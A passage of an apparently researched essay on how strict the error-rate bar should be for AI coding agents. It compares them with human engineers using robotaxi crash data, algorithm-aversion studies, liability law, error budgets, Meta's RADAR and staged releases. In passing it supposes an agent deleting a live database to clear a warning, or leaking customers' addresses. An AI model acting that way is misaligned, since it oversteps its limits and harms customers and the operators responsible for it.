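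The results also cover only Waymo's cars in a few American cities, as the Department for Transport acknowledges. They are strong evidence that a self-driving car *can* do much better than the average driver on injuries, but they provide little evidence of how safe other companies' cars are.

### What the averages leave out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, and then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over to the kerb, as it was designed to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

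A crash table would record this as one serious-injury collision that a person started. Few drivers could have avoided the first impact. But a careful driver who had just hit someone would have found out where she was before driving on, and a comparison of crash rates doesn't count the car's failure to do this.

Cruise's conduct after the crash did at least as much damage. Its early statements emphasised the human driver and left out the dragging. Staff showed regulators a video of the crash but didn't mention the dragging, and in some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, among other failings. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and the company soon stopped driverless trips across the country and recalled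 the software in 950 cars. It later paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition.

The Cruise case supports both people who expect a backlash and those who don't. One badly handled crash helped to end a company that had spent billions. But the industry kept growing, and CTV News reports that robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025. People and regulators seem to have distinguished Cruise from other operators. The outcome might have been different if the first company to hide something had also been the largest.

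Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash, as Waymo's trouble with school buses shows. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The Austin school district then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year, including some times after Waymo had changed its software to prevent this. In December, Waymo issued a recall to update the software in more than 3,000 cars.

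None of the reported cases injured a child, so they did not raise the injury rate. Waymo could therefore have had 92% fewer pedestrian injuries than human drivers while repeatedly breaking a rule meant to protect children. The number of near misses matters because a child will eventually step out from behind one of those buses.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and American school transport officials estimate that they do so tens of millions of times a year. Nobody has published how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met and handled correctly, so we can't tell whether they did worse than the average driver. But a careful and competent driver almost never does this, so by that standard Waymo's 19 cases in one district in a few months are clearly too many.

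The repetition is also more typical of software than of people. A driver fined for passing a bus can change right away, but every Waymo car with the same software will keep treating buses the same way until engineers find a correction that works, and their first attempt apparently didn't. Once they find one, every car gets it, whereas a fine can't correct every human driver.

### Drivers who supervise the car

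Most people who use automated driving use Level 2 systems, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and must be ready to take over. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not keep drivers attentive enough. Drivers who supervise these systems can become complacent, just as people who review an agent's code can.

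NHTSA expects about 3,700 crash reports a year for Level 2 systems and about 5,400 for systems that do the whole driving task. These numbers can't be compared because Level 2 cars are far more common and their makers have to report only the more serious crashes. Carmakers also may never hear about a crash in a customer's car, whereas a robotaxi company knows when one of its own cars crashes.

Under the reporting rule, a crash counts if the system was switched on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Otherwise, the driver would be blamed for a crash even if the system had switched off only a second before impact. This matters for counting agents' errors too, because software failures that an AI contributed to are often recorded as human error, as with the Amazon incident that followed an AI tool's bad advice.

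### What carries over to software

The standard carries over quite well to software engineering. A careful and competent engineer runs the tests, asks for a review and doesn't write code when exhausted. A company could measure its baseline on changes made under those conditions and leave out rushed ones. The agent would then have to match engineers who are working carefully, which is stricter than matching their error rate across all changes but still a standard that people meet.

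Exposure, the amount of work over which errors are counted, is harder to measure in software than on the road. A mile is a fixed unit, but an agent can lower its error rate per change by splitting a task into several changes, or its rate per line by padding a change with extra lines. Even with miles, Waymo's researchers had to adjust for vehicle, type of road and part of town before making comparisons. Studies of pull requests rarely make comparable adjustments. For an equally fair comparison, a company would have to match its agent's changes with engineers' changes of the same type in the same part of the system.

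There is also much less public information about AI agents' errors than about self-driving cars' crashes. American robotaxi companies must report their crashes to a regulator, and Cruise paid a penalty for reporting badly. No comparable rule requires an online shop to report that its agent charged customers twice. Outsiders could check Waymo's crash counts but have no such record for Amazon's AI-assisted changes. A company can at least write its own version of the 30-second rule, for example by marking every failure in which an agent wrote, reviewed or recommended any part of the change.

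The biggest difference between self-driving cars and coding agents is that a software team can often undo a bad deployment, while nobody can undo a collision. The team can give its agent's change to 1% of customers, watch for an hour and restore the old version if something breaks. Releasing early therefore does less harm in software than on the road, and the team doesn't have to rely on a forecast of the agent's failure rate. Ordinary software failures are also much more common than road deaths, so the team can measure their rate with far fewer trials.

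This argument holds only for changes that the shop can undo. Deleting a database that has no backup, or leaking customers' addresses, is more like a car crash. Kalra and Paddock's problem applies fully to such failures, because they are too rare to measure in advance and too harmful to learn about by letting them happen.

RAND's argument about learning from experience is also weaker for agents. A robotaxi company owns the cars, the data and the software, so it can use a mistake in Phoenix to make a correction in Austin. The shop usually rents its agent from another company. Unless the shop tells that company what went wrong, or adds it to the agent's instructions and tests, the agent may make the same mistake next month. A shop that accepts a mediocre agent because it expects the agent to improve with experience should first check that someone is collecting data on the agent's work.

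## Is it a double standard to ask more of machines than of people?

Most rules for self-driving cars require a better record than the average driver's, and a company could set a similar standard for an agent that deploys code. People who favour parity often call this a double standard. In *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect*, McNeilly observes that people excuse a colleague's mistake by saying everyone is human, but treat an AI system's mistake as proof that nobody can trust it.

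He proposes comparing AI with the "Best Available Human Option", the person who would realistically do the work given the limits on time, money and expertise. When his neighbours disagreed about how to share the cost of repaving their road, he asked an AI system for advice, because a lawyer would have cost about as much as the paving. Without the AI system, he would probably have had no legal advice.

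### The argument for parity

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What matters about an error is the harm it does, not who or what made it.
2. An agent and a person with the same error rate do the same harm.
3. Refusing an agent that is at least as good as a person keeps avoidable errors in place.
4. A stricter standard for agents is therefore a bias against machines.

People judge errors by intent as well as harm. An engineer who double-charges customers by accident may cost them as much as one who does it to steal, but nobody would treat the two alike. Someone who would hold agents to the human error rate can accept this, because it concerns blame after the event. The difference in blame doesn't explain why customers should tolerate fewer accidents from an agent than from an engineer.

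Equal error rates don't guarantee equal harm, because an agent may make many more changes than a person and its errors may cluster. The double-standard argument still holds if it compares expected harm instead of error rates, but it then no longer supports parity in the usual sense of equal error rates. An agent might have to fail less often than a person to do the same harm.

A stricter standard causes avoidable errors only when it rules out agents that are better than people. Suppose the shop's engineers make 1,000 changes a month and 4% fail, and the shop will accept an agent only if at most 2% of its changes fail. Refusing an agent with a 3% failure rate leads to ten more failures a month than accepting it would, but refusing one with a 4% failure rate doesn't change the number of failures. RAND's estimate of the lives lost by waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars is about cars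 that are already somewhat safer than human drivers.

Refusing an agent can also prevent errors later. Suppose the refusal pushes the developer of the 3% agent to cut its failure rate to 2% within two months. The shop has 20 extra failures while it waits, then 10 fewer each month than it would have had with the original agent, so it breaks even four months after refusing. But if the developer would have made the same improvement anyway, the shop has gained nothing from those 20 failures. One small customer is unlikely to influence a developer much, though a regulator or a group of large customers might.

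### Do people judge machines more harshly?

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people give up on a machine after seeing it make mistakes. In the first of five studies, 361 people used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Some participants first saw the results of 15 of the model's predictions, some saw the results of 15 of their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus.

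The model was the better choice in all five studies. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and nearly twice as large when they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. Participants who saw both the model's results and the human results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better.

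In the first study, people who hadn't seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 out of 5, higher than their confidence in themselves. Those who had seen its results rated their confidence in it at about 2.6. Seeing their own mistakes didn't significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. This fits McNeilly's explanation that people expect perfection from computers because they have learned to expect it from calculators and ordinary programs.

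These results are good evidence of bias. Participants lost money by choosing their own predictions, and the usual reasons for being stricter with a machine didn't apply, since nobody else could get hurt. However, the experiments used a simple statistical model, and participants saw at most 15 of its predictions before choosing. An engineer who has worked with an agent for a year has much more evidence to judge it by.

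Participants also seemed more willing to bet on the model over another person's predictions than over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that the aversion may be stronger in people whose work the machine could replace. That is a reason for the shop not to let its engineers be the only judges of a coding agent.

By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement. The earlier work they reviewed was mixed. For example, people relied on friends rather than algorithms to recommend books, films and jokes. The two findings are compatible if people trust a machine until they see it fail. Coding agents fail often enough that most of their users will have seen them fail.

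People are also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. An engineer who can edit an agent's pull request may therefore tolerate errors they would not accept from an agent that deploys on its own. That may be reasonable if the engineer's edits remove faults, but participants in the experiments were more willing to use the algorithm even when they could change its forecasts only slightly.

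Surveys suggest that people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) found that people would tolerate the cars only if they were about four to five times as safe. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) traced such demands partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who believes this will see a car with an average record as less safe than their own driving.

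People who believe they drive more safely than average aren't always wrong, because a few reckless drivers can push the average death rate well above everyone else's. A careful driver would be right to refuse a self-driving car that only matched the average. Likewise, a software company whose engineers break fewer deployments than the industry average would be right to refuse an AI agent that only matched that average.

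People can also be too lenient with machines. Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about fatal crashes in cars that a person and a machine controlled together. When only one of the two made an error, people mostly blamed the one that made it. When both made errors, they blamed the machine less. If this carries over to software, an engineer who approves an agent's faulty change may take most of the blame, and the company may keep using an agent it should have replaced.

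Companies that sell agents complain about harsh judgement too. Fin's *Why do we expect our AI products to be flawless?* argues that customers call its customer-service agent slow and error-prone when their own staff are slower and make more mistakes. For example, it says the agent can issue a refund in 90 seconds, while a person might take up to a day. But Fin has an interest in a lower standard, and it gives no error rates for its agent or the staff. It also blames "automation bias" for the extra scrutiny, although the term normally means checking a machine too little.

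Some people are biased against machines, at least after seeing them fail. That doesn't settle what the standard should be, because some reasons to ask more of an agent don't depend on this bias.

### Who answers for an agent's mistakes?

People can usually forgive an engineer whose code charges customers twice, partly because they expect the engineer to feel bad and be more careful next time. A manager can ask the engineer what went wrong, and can dismiss one who keeps making the same mistake. An agent can apologize too, but its next code change will be no safer unless someone alters its instructions, tests or model.

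A supporter of parity can reply that customers rarely deal with the engineer. They complain to the shop, which can refund them whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Employers usually have to pay for their employees' careless mistakes too. If the fear of dismissal makes engineers more careful, it has already lowered the human error rate, so lowering the agent's permitted rate for the same reason would count that fear twice.

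This is a good reply as long as some company accepts responsibility. But the shop may blame the agent's developer, while the developer points to a contract that makes the shop bear all losses. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes. A stricter error rate would make such losses rarer, but customers who still suffered them would get nothing back. A clear promise of compensation would help those customers more than a slightly better agent.

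Money can't repair every kind of harm. If a shop's AI agent leaks a customer's home address to a violent former partner, a refund is little use. Harm like this has to be prevented, not compensated for afterwards. But the same is true when an engineer causes the leak, so this is a reason to be strict with agents and people alike.

The law review article *Just Strict Liability* argues that delegating care to a machine can itself wrong other people. On this view, people owe one another a kind of attention that a machine can't give, because it doesn't perceive or act as a person would. Someone who delegates that work to a machine therefore owes compensation for the harm that follows, even if the decision to delegate was reasonable. This may be convincing for a nurse or a childminder, but it is less so for a payment service, since few customers expect personal attention from the engineer who maintains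 it. The argument also concerns who should pay after an error and doesn't settle how many errors are acceptable.

Responsibility becomes more concentrated when machines take over. Suppose 1,000 people a year die on a country's roads, and one company's cars then take over half the driving at half the human death rate. Total deaths fall to 750, but the company is now responsible for 250 of them. Before, hundreds of drivers were each responsible for one or two. The company will face lawsuits and headlines that no individual driver did, and it would be unfair to hold the 250 deaths against it without counting the 250 lives it saved. But because the company sees all of its crashes, it can look for a common cause and correct it, which individual drivers could not do.

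### People who never agreed to the risk

In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), the law professor Herbosch distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI agent from people who have no choice. A client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool, for example, has chosen the risk. But a patient may not know that the doctor used an AI system to read a scan, and a cyclist can't know that the car behind is partly automated.

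The shop's customers are like the patient. The shop saves money by using the agent, while the customers may suffer its errors without knowing it exists. Herbosch argues that such victims should be able to claim against both the developer and the company that deployed the agent. Leaving the loss with the victim can sometimes encourage people to take care, but this does no good if they don't know about the risk or can't avoid it.

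One reply is that the customers never agreed to the engineers' errors either. They didn't choose the engineers, and most don't know how often the shop's deployments fail. If the agent causes the same amount of harm to the same people, it exposes them to no new risk. The shop could tell customers about the agent, but they couldn't do much with that information without knowing its error rate.

Consent matters more if the agent changes who gets hurt. Suppose the engineers' errors cost 100 customers $20 each in a typical month, and the agent's errors cost one customer $2,000. The total is the same, but the customer who loses $2,000 is far worse off than under the engineers and has a reason to object that the other 99 don't. The shop could address this by refunding the loss promptly or by setting a stricter limit on large losses.

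### When improvement is cheap

American courts often decide whether someone was careless with a rule named after the judge Learned Hand. A person should take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

This rule can require more of an agent than of a person without any double standard. Suppose a mistake costs $2,000 and occurs in one change out of 10,000, whether a person or an agent makes the change. Preventing it is then worth 20 cents per change. A $1,000 training course would stop one engineer from making the mistake, but at 500 changes a year it would save only $100 a year and take ten years to pay for itself. Correcting the mistake in a model costs $1 million, which pays for itself after 5 million changes, and agents now open many times that number of pull requests on GitHub in a month. The rule would therefore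 require the developer to correct the model, but would hardly require the engineer to take the course.

Some improvements take almost no effort. In tests by Wu and colleagues, adding one sentence that asked for secure code nearly doubled the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that both worked and were secure. A company that left the sentence out could hardly defend the resulting flaws by saying that its human engineers made as many.

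But improvement isn't always easy. The same sentence barely helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Herbosch accepts that further training eventually costs more than it is worth, and he doesn't think the law should require endless refinement. A correction can also introduce a new fault, which reaches every copy as quickly as the correction does. The shop rents its agent, so it can change the instructions and tests but not the model. If only the developer can meet a higher standard, the shop may have no choice but to refuse the agent.

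A supporter of parity can also say that easy improvement is a reason to keep improving an agent, not to refuse one that already matches people. This seems right, and it separates the decision to accept an agent from the decision to keep improving it. The shop could accept an agent at the human error rate and still insist that its developer correct known faults. Herbosch argues that the law should encourage developers to keep improving an agent after it outperforms people, since stopping there would leave preventable harm in place.

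He gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system that beats human doctors but is out of date. The doctor may still be negligent if a much better system was reasonably available. McNeilly's benchmark compares AI only with the best available person, so it would miss this. Once several agents are better than people at a task, the realistic alternative to a mediocre agent is a better agent.

McNeilly makes exceptions for air safety, nuclear power, some medical procedures and criminal sentencing, where he thinks people should aim for perfection. These exceptions fit the Learned Hand rule. When the potential loss (L) is very large, even burdensome precautions are worth taking, whether a person or a machine does the work. Airlines already ask much more of their pilots than most employers ask of their drivers.

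### How the law treats people and products

When a person hurts someone by accident, the victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the person took less care than a reasonable person would have. A manufacturer, however, may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. Someone hurt by an exploding boiler, for example, has to show that a defect in the boiler caused the harm, but not that anyone at the factory was careless.

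The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends liability without fault to software, including AI systems and cloud software. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Each member state has to write the rules into its national law, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian parliament still had no government bill. Januschewsky, who builds his own software with Claude Code, argues that these rules matter more to small software firms than the EU's AI Act does.

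European law's definition of a product covers software regardless of who or what wrote it. If a faulty update to a heating app lets a family's pipes freeze and burst, the family has the same claim whether an engineer or an AI agent wrote the update. For this kind of work, the law has no double standard. But it treats products more strictly than people's own conduct, so the standard can change when a company replaces a person, such as an adviser, with an AI product.

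Liability without fault also covers less than the phrase suggests. It protects individuals, not companies, and only against certain kinds of damage.

| What a defective product does | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A heating app lets a home's pipes freeze and burst | Yes | Damage to private property |
| An update deletes a customer's only copy of family photos | Yes | Loss of private data |
| A payment service charges a customer twice | No | Purely financial loss |
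| A receipt page reveals customers' addresses | No | Infringement of privacy |
| An update destroys a builder's business records | No | Loss of data used for work |

Victims of the last three failures may have claims under other laws, such as contract or data protection law. But the shop's most ordinary failure, the double charge, falls outside the new rules. ActuIA likewise says that companies that sell agents under their own brand are liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

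A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. This test sets no fixed error rate, human or otherwise, so a court could decide that the public is entitled to expect more of an agent than of a person, especially where lives are at stake. A manufacturer doesn't have to match the best agent on the market, because the existence of a better product doesn't by itself make a product defective. But a manufacturer can't escape liability just by listing everything that might go wrong.

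Several provisions seem to be written with AI systems in view. A manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It is also liable for harm from faulty updates and from the lack of security updates it could have supplied. If an attacker exploits a vulnerability that made the product defective, the manufacturer owes no less because of the attacker's part in the harm. A victim who would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect in a complex system may only have to show that a defect was likely, without explaining how the system works. But a manufacturer can generally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

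American product liability law is often less strict than its reputation. Herbosch explains that when a victim blames a product's design, many courts ask whether the manufacturer could have reduced the risk with a reasonable alternative design, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers are more clearly liable regardless of care when the defect is in manufacturing, meaning that a particular item departs from its intended design. An AI model doesn't fit neatly into either category, and Herbosch argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect.

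### Should courts judge an agent like a reasonable person?

Abbott (2018) argues in *The Reasonable Computer* that this legal difference discourages people from using safer machines. Suppose human drivers cause 100 accidents, 40 of them through carelessness, and each accident costs $10,000. The drivers owe $400,000, and the victims of the other 60 accidents bear $600,000 themselves. If a machine doing the same driving causes 80 accidents and its supplier has to pay for all of them, the supplier owes $800,000, twice what the drivers owed, even though total harm is a fifth lower.

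Abbott proposes that a supplier who can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person should be liable only for negligence. Courts would judge what the machine did as they would judge a person's act, and the supplier would still pay if the machine acted negligently. Suppose 30 of the machine's 80 accidents would count as negligent if a person had caused them. The supplier then owes $300,000, less than the human drivers owed, so it has a reason to offer the safer machine.

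However, the victims of the other 50 accidents would now bear $500,000 that the supplier would have paid under the stricter rule. The drivers' bill was small only because their victims bore most of the cost. Making people liable without fault would also put both under the same rule. The drivers would then pay $1 million and the machine's supplier $800,000, and every victim would be compensated. Herbosch prefers to keep strict liability for developers whose agents harm people who had no choice. Where an agent has wide benefits that its developer can't charge for, he suggests that insurance schemes or public subsidies could cover part of the cost.

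A reasonable-person test differs from parity because it applies to one act at a time. An agent that fails in only 2% of its changes may still make a mistake that no competent engineer would make, such as deleting a live database to get rid of a warning. That mistake would be acceptable under parity because the overall error rate is low, but Abbott's test would make the supplier liable for it regardless of the agent's record. In other cases the test is more lenient than parity, because an agent could fail often without the supplier being liable if reasonable engineers would have made the same mistakes.

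The evidence on coding agents doesn't clearly meet Abbott's condition, since studies disagree about whether agents' changes fail more often than people's. A supplier might be able to show that its agent is safer than a reasonable engineer for one kind of change, but not yet for software changes in general.

Herbosch applies the reasonable-person test to the people and companies behind an agent. A court would ask whether the shop chose an agent suitable for payments, understood its limits and supervised it sensibly. Using an AI agent wouldn't in itself raise the standard of care. He even sees a case for relaxing it slightly for people who supervise AI systems during long, repetitive tasks, because nobody can stay alert indefinitely. This would be fairer to tired reviewers than blaming them for every missed fault, but it would protect customers only if the shop or the developer had to pay instead.

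Some legal scholars doubt that AI needs new liability rules. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that calls to overturn conventional liability for robots are ahistorical and unnecessary. The title adapts a legal phrase meaning "the thing speaks for itself", which courts use when an accident is itself evidence of carelessness. Casey wants to simplify how courts decide who was at fault.

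European politicians disagree about this too. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, where everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wanted AI companies to be held responsible for harm as other manufacturers are, which isn't a special burden on AI.

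She also wants the rules to cover testing and development. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents with agents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm a system causes before it goes on sale. The new product rules apply only to products that have reached the market or entered service, so they may not cover damage an agent does to a company's systems during a test. They wouldn't cover a company's losses in any case.

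Abbott's proposal could eventually reverse the double standard. He argues that courts should judge people against machines once machines are safer than people and practical to use. Someone who chose to drive, and hit a cyclist whom an automated car would have avoided, would have to pay damages even if they had driven as well as they could. This builds on existing law, since the reasonable-person standard already ignores whether a clumsy person was trying their best. Herbosch agrees that failing to use AI could sometimes be negligent where properly supervised AI does better than people. If supervised agents came to write better payment code than people, a shop that let its engineers write the code unaided might have to explain why it hadn't used an agent.

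## How strict should the bar be for a given change, and how can it be checked?

A company has to decide in advance how often an agent may fail. Organisations that have already decided disagree about whether to consider the human error rate at all.

### Rules already in use

*Companies want AI to be better than the average human* (Kahn, 2025) reports a commitment that Simon Robinson, executive editor of the news agency Reuters, described at a meeting in Oxford. Reuters won't use an AI tool to produce news unless it makes fewer errors on average than people doing the same task. It has begun to translate stories automatically because the software now makes fewer errors than human translators. Reuters's rule is slightly stricter than requiring AI to match people, since a tie isn't enough, and Kahn writes that most companies use a similar one.

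A language model scored 92% on the exam that safety engineers at the oil company BP have to pass, which was better than the average person's score. But BP's experts couldn't tell why the model had missed the other 8%, and they wondered how often people would have missed the same questions. Despite its score, they weren't confident enough to use it as a safety adviser, where a mistake can be catastrophic.

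The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, holds a person responsible for a faulty AI-assisted change but leaves each maintainer to decide how good a change has to be, without setting an error rate. Its guide for contributors, *AI Coding Assistants*, forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor may legally submit the code. A person has to review the AI's code, add that line and take full responsibility. An assistant that finds a bug must normally try to trigger it on demand, write and test a fix, and say what it couldn't test. It must never send anything itself. The policy grew out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers, who also wanted contributors to disclose their tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

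Gentoo, a project that packages Linux for users, went further and banned code made with AI assistance. Górny (2024), who proposed the ban, announced that Gentoo's council had approved it unanimously. The council's reasons were copyright, quality and ethics, according to heise online's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*. The council can revisit the ban if someone makes the case for a tool that raises none of these concerns, so an agent with a much lower error rate than people would still fail on copyright and ethics.

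Aviation has the most detailed limits, which depend on what a failure would do. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator for makers of large aircraft, gives these upper limits for system failures.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
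| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

None of these limits refers to how often a person would make the same mistake. A catastrophic failure must have a low probability, and the design must also ensure that no single fault can cause one.

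The last limit is too low to check by counting failures. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, it would take about 1,000 years without such a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below one in a billion. The FAA therefore accepts analysis of the design. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, including much software, it looks for a disciplined process of stating requirements and checking that the system meets them, and it expects more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

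### Error budgets

Google and many other software companies limit failures with an error budget, a fixed allowance of failure per period. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes one for a game service that aims to answer 99.9% of requests successfully. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 of them may fail. While the service is within budget, the team can keep releasing changes. Once it exceeds the budget, the team stops all changes except the most urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review.

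The budget is the same whether a person or an agent made the faulty change. It also limits total harm, so the permitted failure rate falls as the number of changes rises:

allowed failure rate = (budget − errors from other causes) ÷ (number of changes × average errors per failed change)

Suppose the shop has a budget of 1,000 failed requests, and hardware faults and bank outages use 400 of them, leaving 600 for changes. If it makes 300 changes and each failed change causes 50 failed requests, 4% of changes may fail. With 900 changes, the limit drops to 1.3%. But if the shop catches failures sooner, so that each causes only 10 failed requests, 6.7% of the 900 changes may fail.

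If an agent shares a budget with the engineers, it can use up the budget and leave them unable to release anything. The shop could give the agent its own part of the budget and stop only the agent's changes when that runs out. It should then also stop the agent from writing more, because unreleased changes would pile up faster with an agent than with people. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep building features during a freeze, the backlog makes a series of broken releases almost inevitable when the freeze ends.

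Error budgets also miss some of the worst failures. When the payment service charged customers twice, each request may have been recorded as a success. A request also counts as successful when the receipt page gives an attacker the password file. Thurgood's policy covers part of this problem by requiring the team to work on reliability if the service appears to be within budget only because errors were misclassified. The shop still needs a separate limit for failures that don't show up as failed requests.

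### A graded bar

Several recent designs give an agent more freedom where a mistake would do less damage. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) proposes that "Authority follows blast radius and reversibility", where blast radius means how much a failure could affect. Under its rules, an agent may rearrange the inside of a component on its own. It may also add something that other components can use, but a person reviews the addition later. If a change would break other components, a person must approve it before the merge.

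The shop could use a similar system with three kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Examples | Bar for the agent | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily reversed | Page layout, a feature with an off switch | The human error rate, within the error budget | Staged release and automatic rollback |
| Costly to reverse | Payment logic, stock records | Half the rate of careful engineers | An engineer's review before release |
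| Irreversible or security-critical | Deleting data, access rights, customers' addresses | A very low fixed limit on severe failures, for agents and people alike | A person's approval, and permissions that keep the agent from acting alone |

The rates in such a table can be calculated from expected harm. Suppose the shop will accept an expected loss of $10 per change. If a failure costs $200 for the first kind of change, $2,000 for the second and $1 million for the third, the permitted failure rates are 5%, 0.5% and 0.001%. If the shop's engineers fail 5% of the time on the first kind and 1% on the second, the agent has to match them on the first and fail half as often on the second.

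By this arithmetic, the engineers' own payment changes are too risky, since a 1% failure rate costs an average of $20 per change. The shop should check those more carefully too. If it is stricter only with the agent, it needs another reason, such as the agent's much larger number of changes or its tendency to repeat a mistake.

Whether a change can be undone depends partly on how the team prepares it. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) lists changes that can't be undone, including a deleted database column, a sent email and a new version of a mobile app. But a team can make some of these changes reversible by adding the new column first and keeping the old one until it is sure, or by releasing the app with a new feature switched off. The shop can correct a mistaken payment only by making a second one, so it should write and test its refund code before it needs it.

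Meta already uses a graded bar on a large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that merges some changes without a human reviewer. One model scores how likely each change is to cause an incident, and a language model then reads the code. Many of the AI-written changes come from runbooks, which are standing instructions for one narrow job, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely reverted or rejected them. Meta also limits how many changes each runbook can merge in a day and permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas.

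RADAR is more lenient with AI than with people in one respect. A change from an approved runbook can qualify if its risk score is in the safest 50% of all changes. Other automated changes must be in the safest 20%, and changes written by people must be in the safest 5% by default. The lower bar for automated changes makes sense if a narrow, repeated job with a good record is more predictable than whatever an engineer is working on. It also suggests that a company can trust an agent with one task well before it trusts the agent in general.

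RADAR had merged more than 331,000 changes when Adams and colleagues wrote. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. However, RADAR selects changes that look safe, so this isn't a fair comparison with human review. An earlier Meta study, *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), shows how much difference selection alone can make. The half of changes that its basic model rated riskier caused 84.6% of severe incidents, so the safer half caused them less than a fifth as often. RADAR's results are good evidence that Meta can find a large group of low-risk changes, but they don't show that automated review catches more faults than people would.

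The safer half still caused 15.4% of the severe incidents. Under a graded bar, a dangerous change will sometimes end up in the low-risk group, so even the lightest checks have to limit the damage it can do.

### Staged release and rollback

A staged release limits damage by giving a new version to a few customers first. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives an example in which a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives. Sending it only 5% of traffic, instead of releasing it to everyone at once, reduces the overall error rate from 20% to 1%. The team can also compare the two versions side by side and restore the old one.

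This can justify a looser failure rate, and a formula shows how much looser. If the trial catches a share c of faults while a share e of customers has the new version, and catching a fault takes equally long with or without the trial, then:

average severity with staged release = severity without it × [1 − c × (1 − e)]

If the trial includes 5% of customers and catches 80% of faults, average severity falls to 24% of what it was. The shop could then let about 17% of changes fail and do no more harm to customers than a 4% failure rate did without staged release. If the trial catches only 30% of faults, that 17% drops to less than 6%. Shrinking the trial from 5% of customers to 1% would barely help in either case, because most of the remaining harm comes from faults the trial misses.

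Stripe's record suggests that this can work. By paddo's account, Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in a year, and automatic checks rolled back 1,100 of those releases, or 18%. If every rollback counts as a failed change, Stripe did worse than the median team in DORA's survey, but its service was still more than 99.999% reliable. Stripe hasn't said how many of the rollbacks were false alarms.

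The looser rate is justified only if the agent's changes are staged and the engineers' changes go to everyone at once. If the shop stages its engineers' releases too, their failures also become less severe, and the agent has to match their failure rate again. Each rollback also takes someone's time, so the engineers may object to a 17% failure rate even if customers don't.

A trial catches a fault only if the conditions that trigger the fault occur during the trial. Suppose the bank responds late to one payment in 2,000. A trial of 600 payments has a 26% chance of including at least one late response, and the shop would need about 6,000 payments for a 95% chance. Google also notes that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a trial at a quiet hour probably won't reveal them. No trial of a few hours would have caught Microsoft's faulty July update, because it did no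 harm for months.

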